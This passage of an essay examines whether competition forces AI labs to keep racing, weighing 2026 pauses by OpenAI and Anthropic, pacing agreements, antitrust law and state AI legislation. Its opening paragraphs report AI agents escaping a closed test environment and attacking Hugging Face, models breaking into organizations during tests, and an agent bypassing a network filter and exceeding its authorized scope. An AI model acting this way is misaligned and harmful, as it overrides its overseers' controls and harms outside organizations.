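The events of that summer partly tested Alexander's line that "no one else has any choice in the matter". In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on Astra, its next model. Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios'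 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI said that it paused training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, announced on 31 August that it had halted its outside cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter. OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

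Alexander's line is false if taken literally. OpenAI stopped before any law or agreement required it to, and it did not go out of business. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for two weeks is still two and a half months ahead, so the largest firms have some of the slack that Nintil said real businesses have.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about the harder claim, that competitors can't give up a real advantage for the sake of others. OpenAI had selfish reasons to fix the problem first, because an agent that hacks strangers exposes its owner to lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. The pauses also followed accidents, and those with a known end lasted only weeks. A proper test would be a company that stopped for a year before anything had gone wrong, while a rival was gaining on it.

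Holding back a product may also be the form of restraint that sets a company back least. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that shelves a model loses sales, but if it keeps using the model to build the next one, it hardly falls behind in developing more capable AI, the part of the race that most frightens the people who signed the letters.

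Fundraising did not slow down either. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but by December Mowshowitz thought neither company was giving them the full access of an employee, because each had intellectual property to protect. Companies guard such secrets mainly because rivals would use them, so competition has already weakened a measure meant to restrain it. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

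A longer pause would probably require an agreement, but Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat an agreement to slow AI down as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids. An existing exemption for joint research offers only partial protection, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. AI companies face the same difficulty as the garment-maker. This supports Polanyi's followers more than Alexander, because Congress wrote the rule that makes the companies compete and could write an exception.

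The American Conservative calls the proposed arrangement a cartel that would protect Anthropic from small companies that can't afford to comply with heavy rules. Wedgwood's firm also stood to gain from the law it asked for, and the children still benefited. Judging a pacing agreement requires looking at its terms and at who enforces them.

### What the legislators passed

State legislators acted as if competition still left them room to regulate AI. An industry association counted 1,134 state bills on AI in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California limited employers' freedom to fire people based only on an AI's decision, after its governor vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in 2025. Of the measures passed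 that year, California's comes closest to what the unions wanted from the Declaration.

Other states retreated, including Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law based on notices while xAI and the federal Justice Department were suing over the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

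Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within fifteen days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

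A theory of competitive pressure would predict some of this, since states compete for investment and a governor may fear that companies will move to a neighbour with looser rules. But the documented pressure in Utah and Colorado came from a White House letter and two lawsuits. Voters can remove the people who write such letters, as they removed Fiefia's opponent. Fiefia told a conference in Washington on 1 December that he would bring his bill back. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the industry's representative on the same panel agreed that AI needed more oversight but wanted a single national standard.

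Congress has moved in the same direction. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for the largest developers. In November one of its sponsors proposed a version that would let stronger state laws stand. Neither that bill nor Fiefia's would limit how fast a company may train its models. So far, legislators have found it easier to require disclosure than to slow companies down.

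Democrats won the House in the November elections. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* notes that some members of Congress have proposed pausing AI development. Cato welcomes the likelihood that Trump would veto any such law. Two-thirds of each house could override his veto, and his term ends in January 2029.
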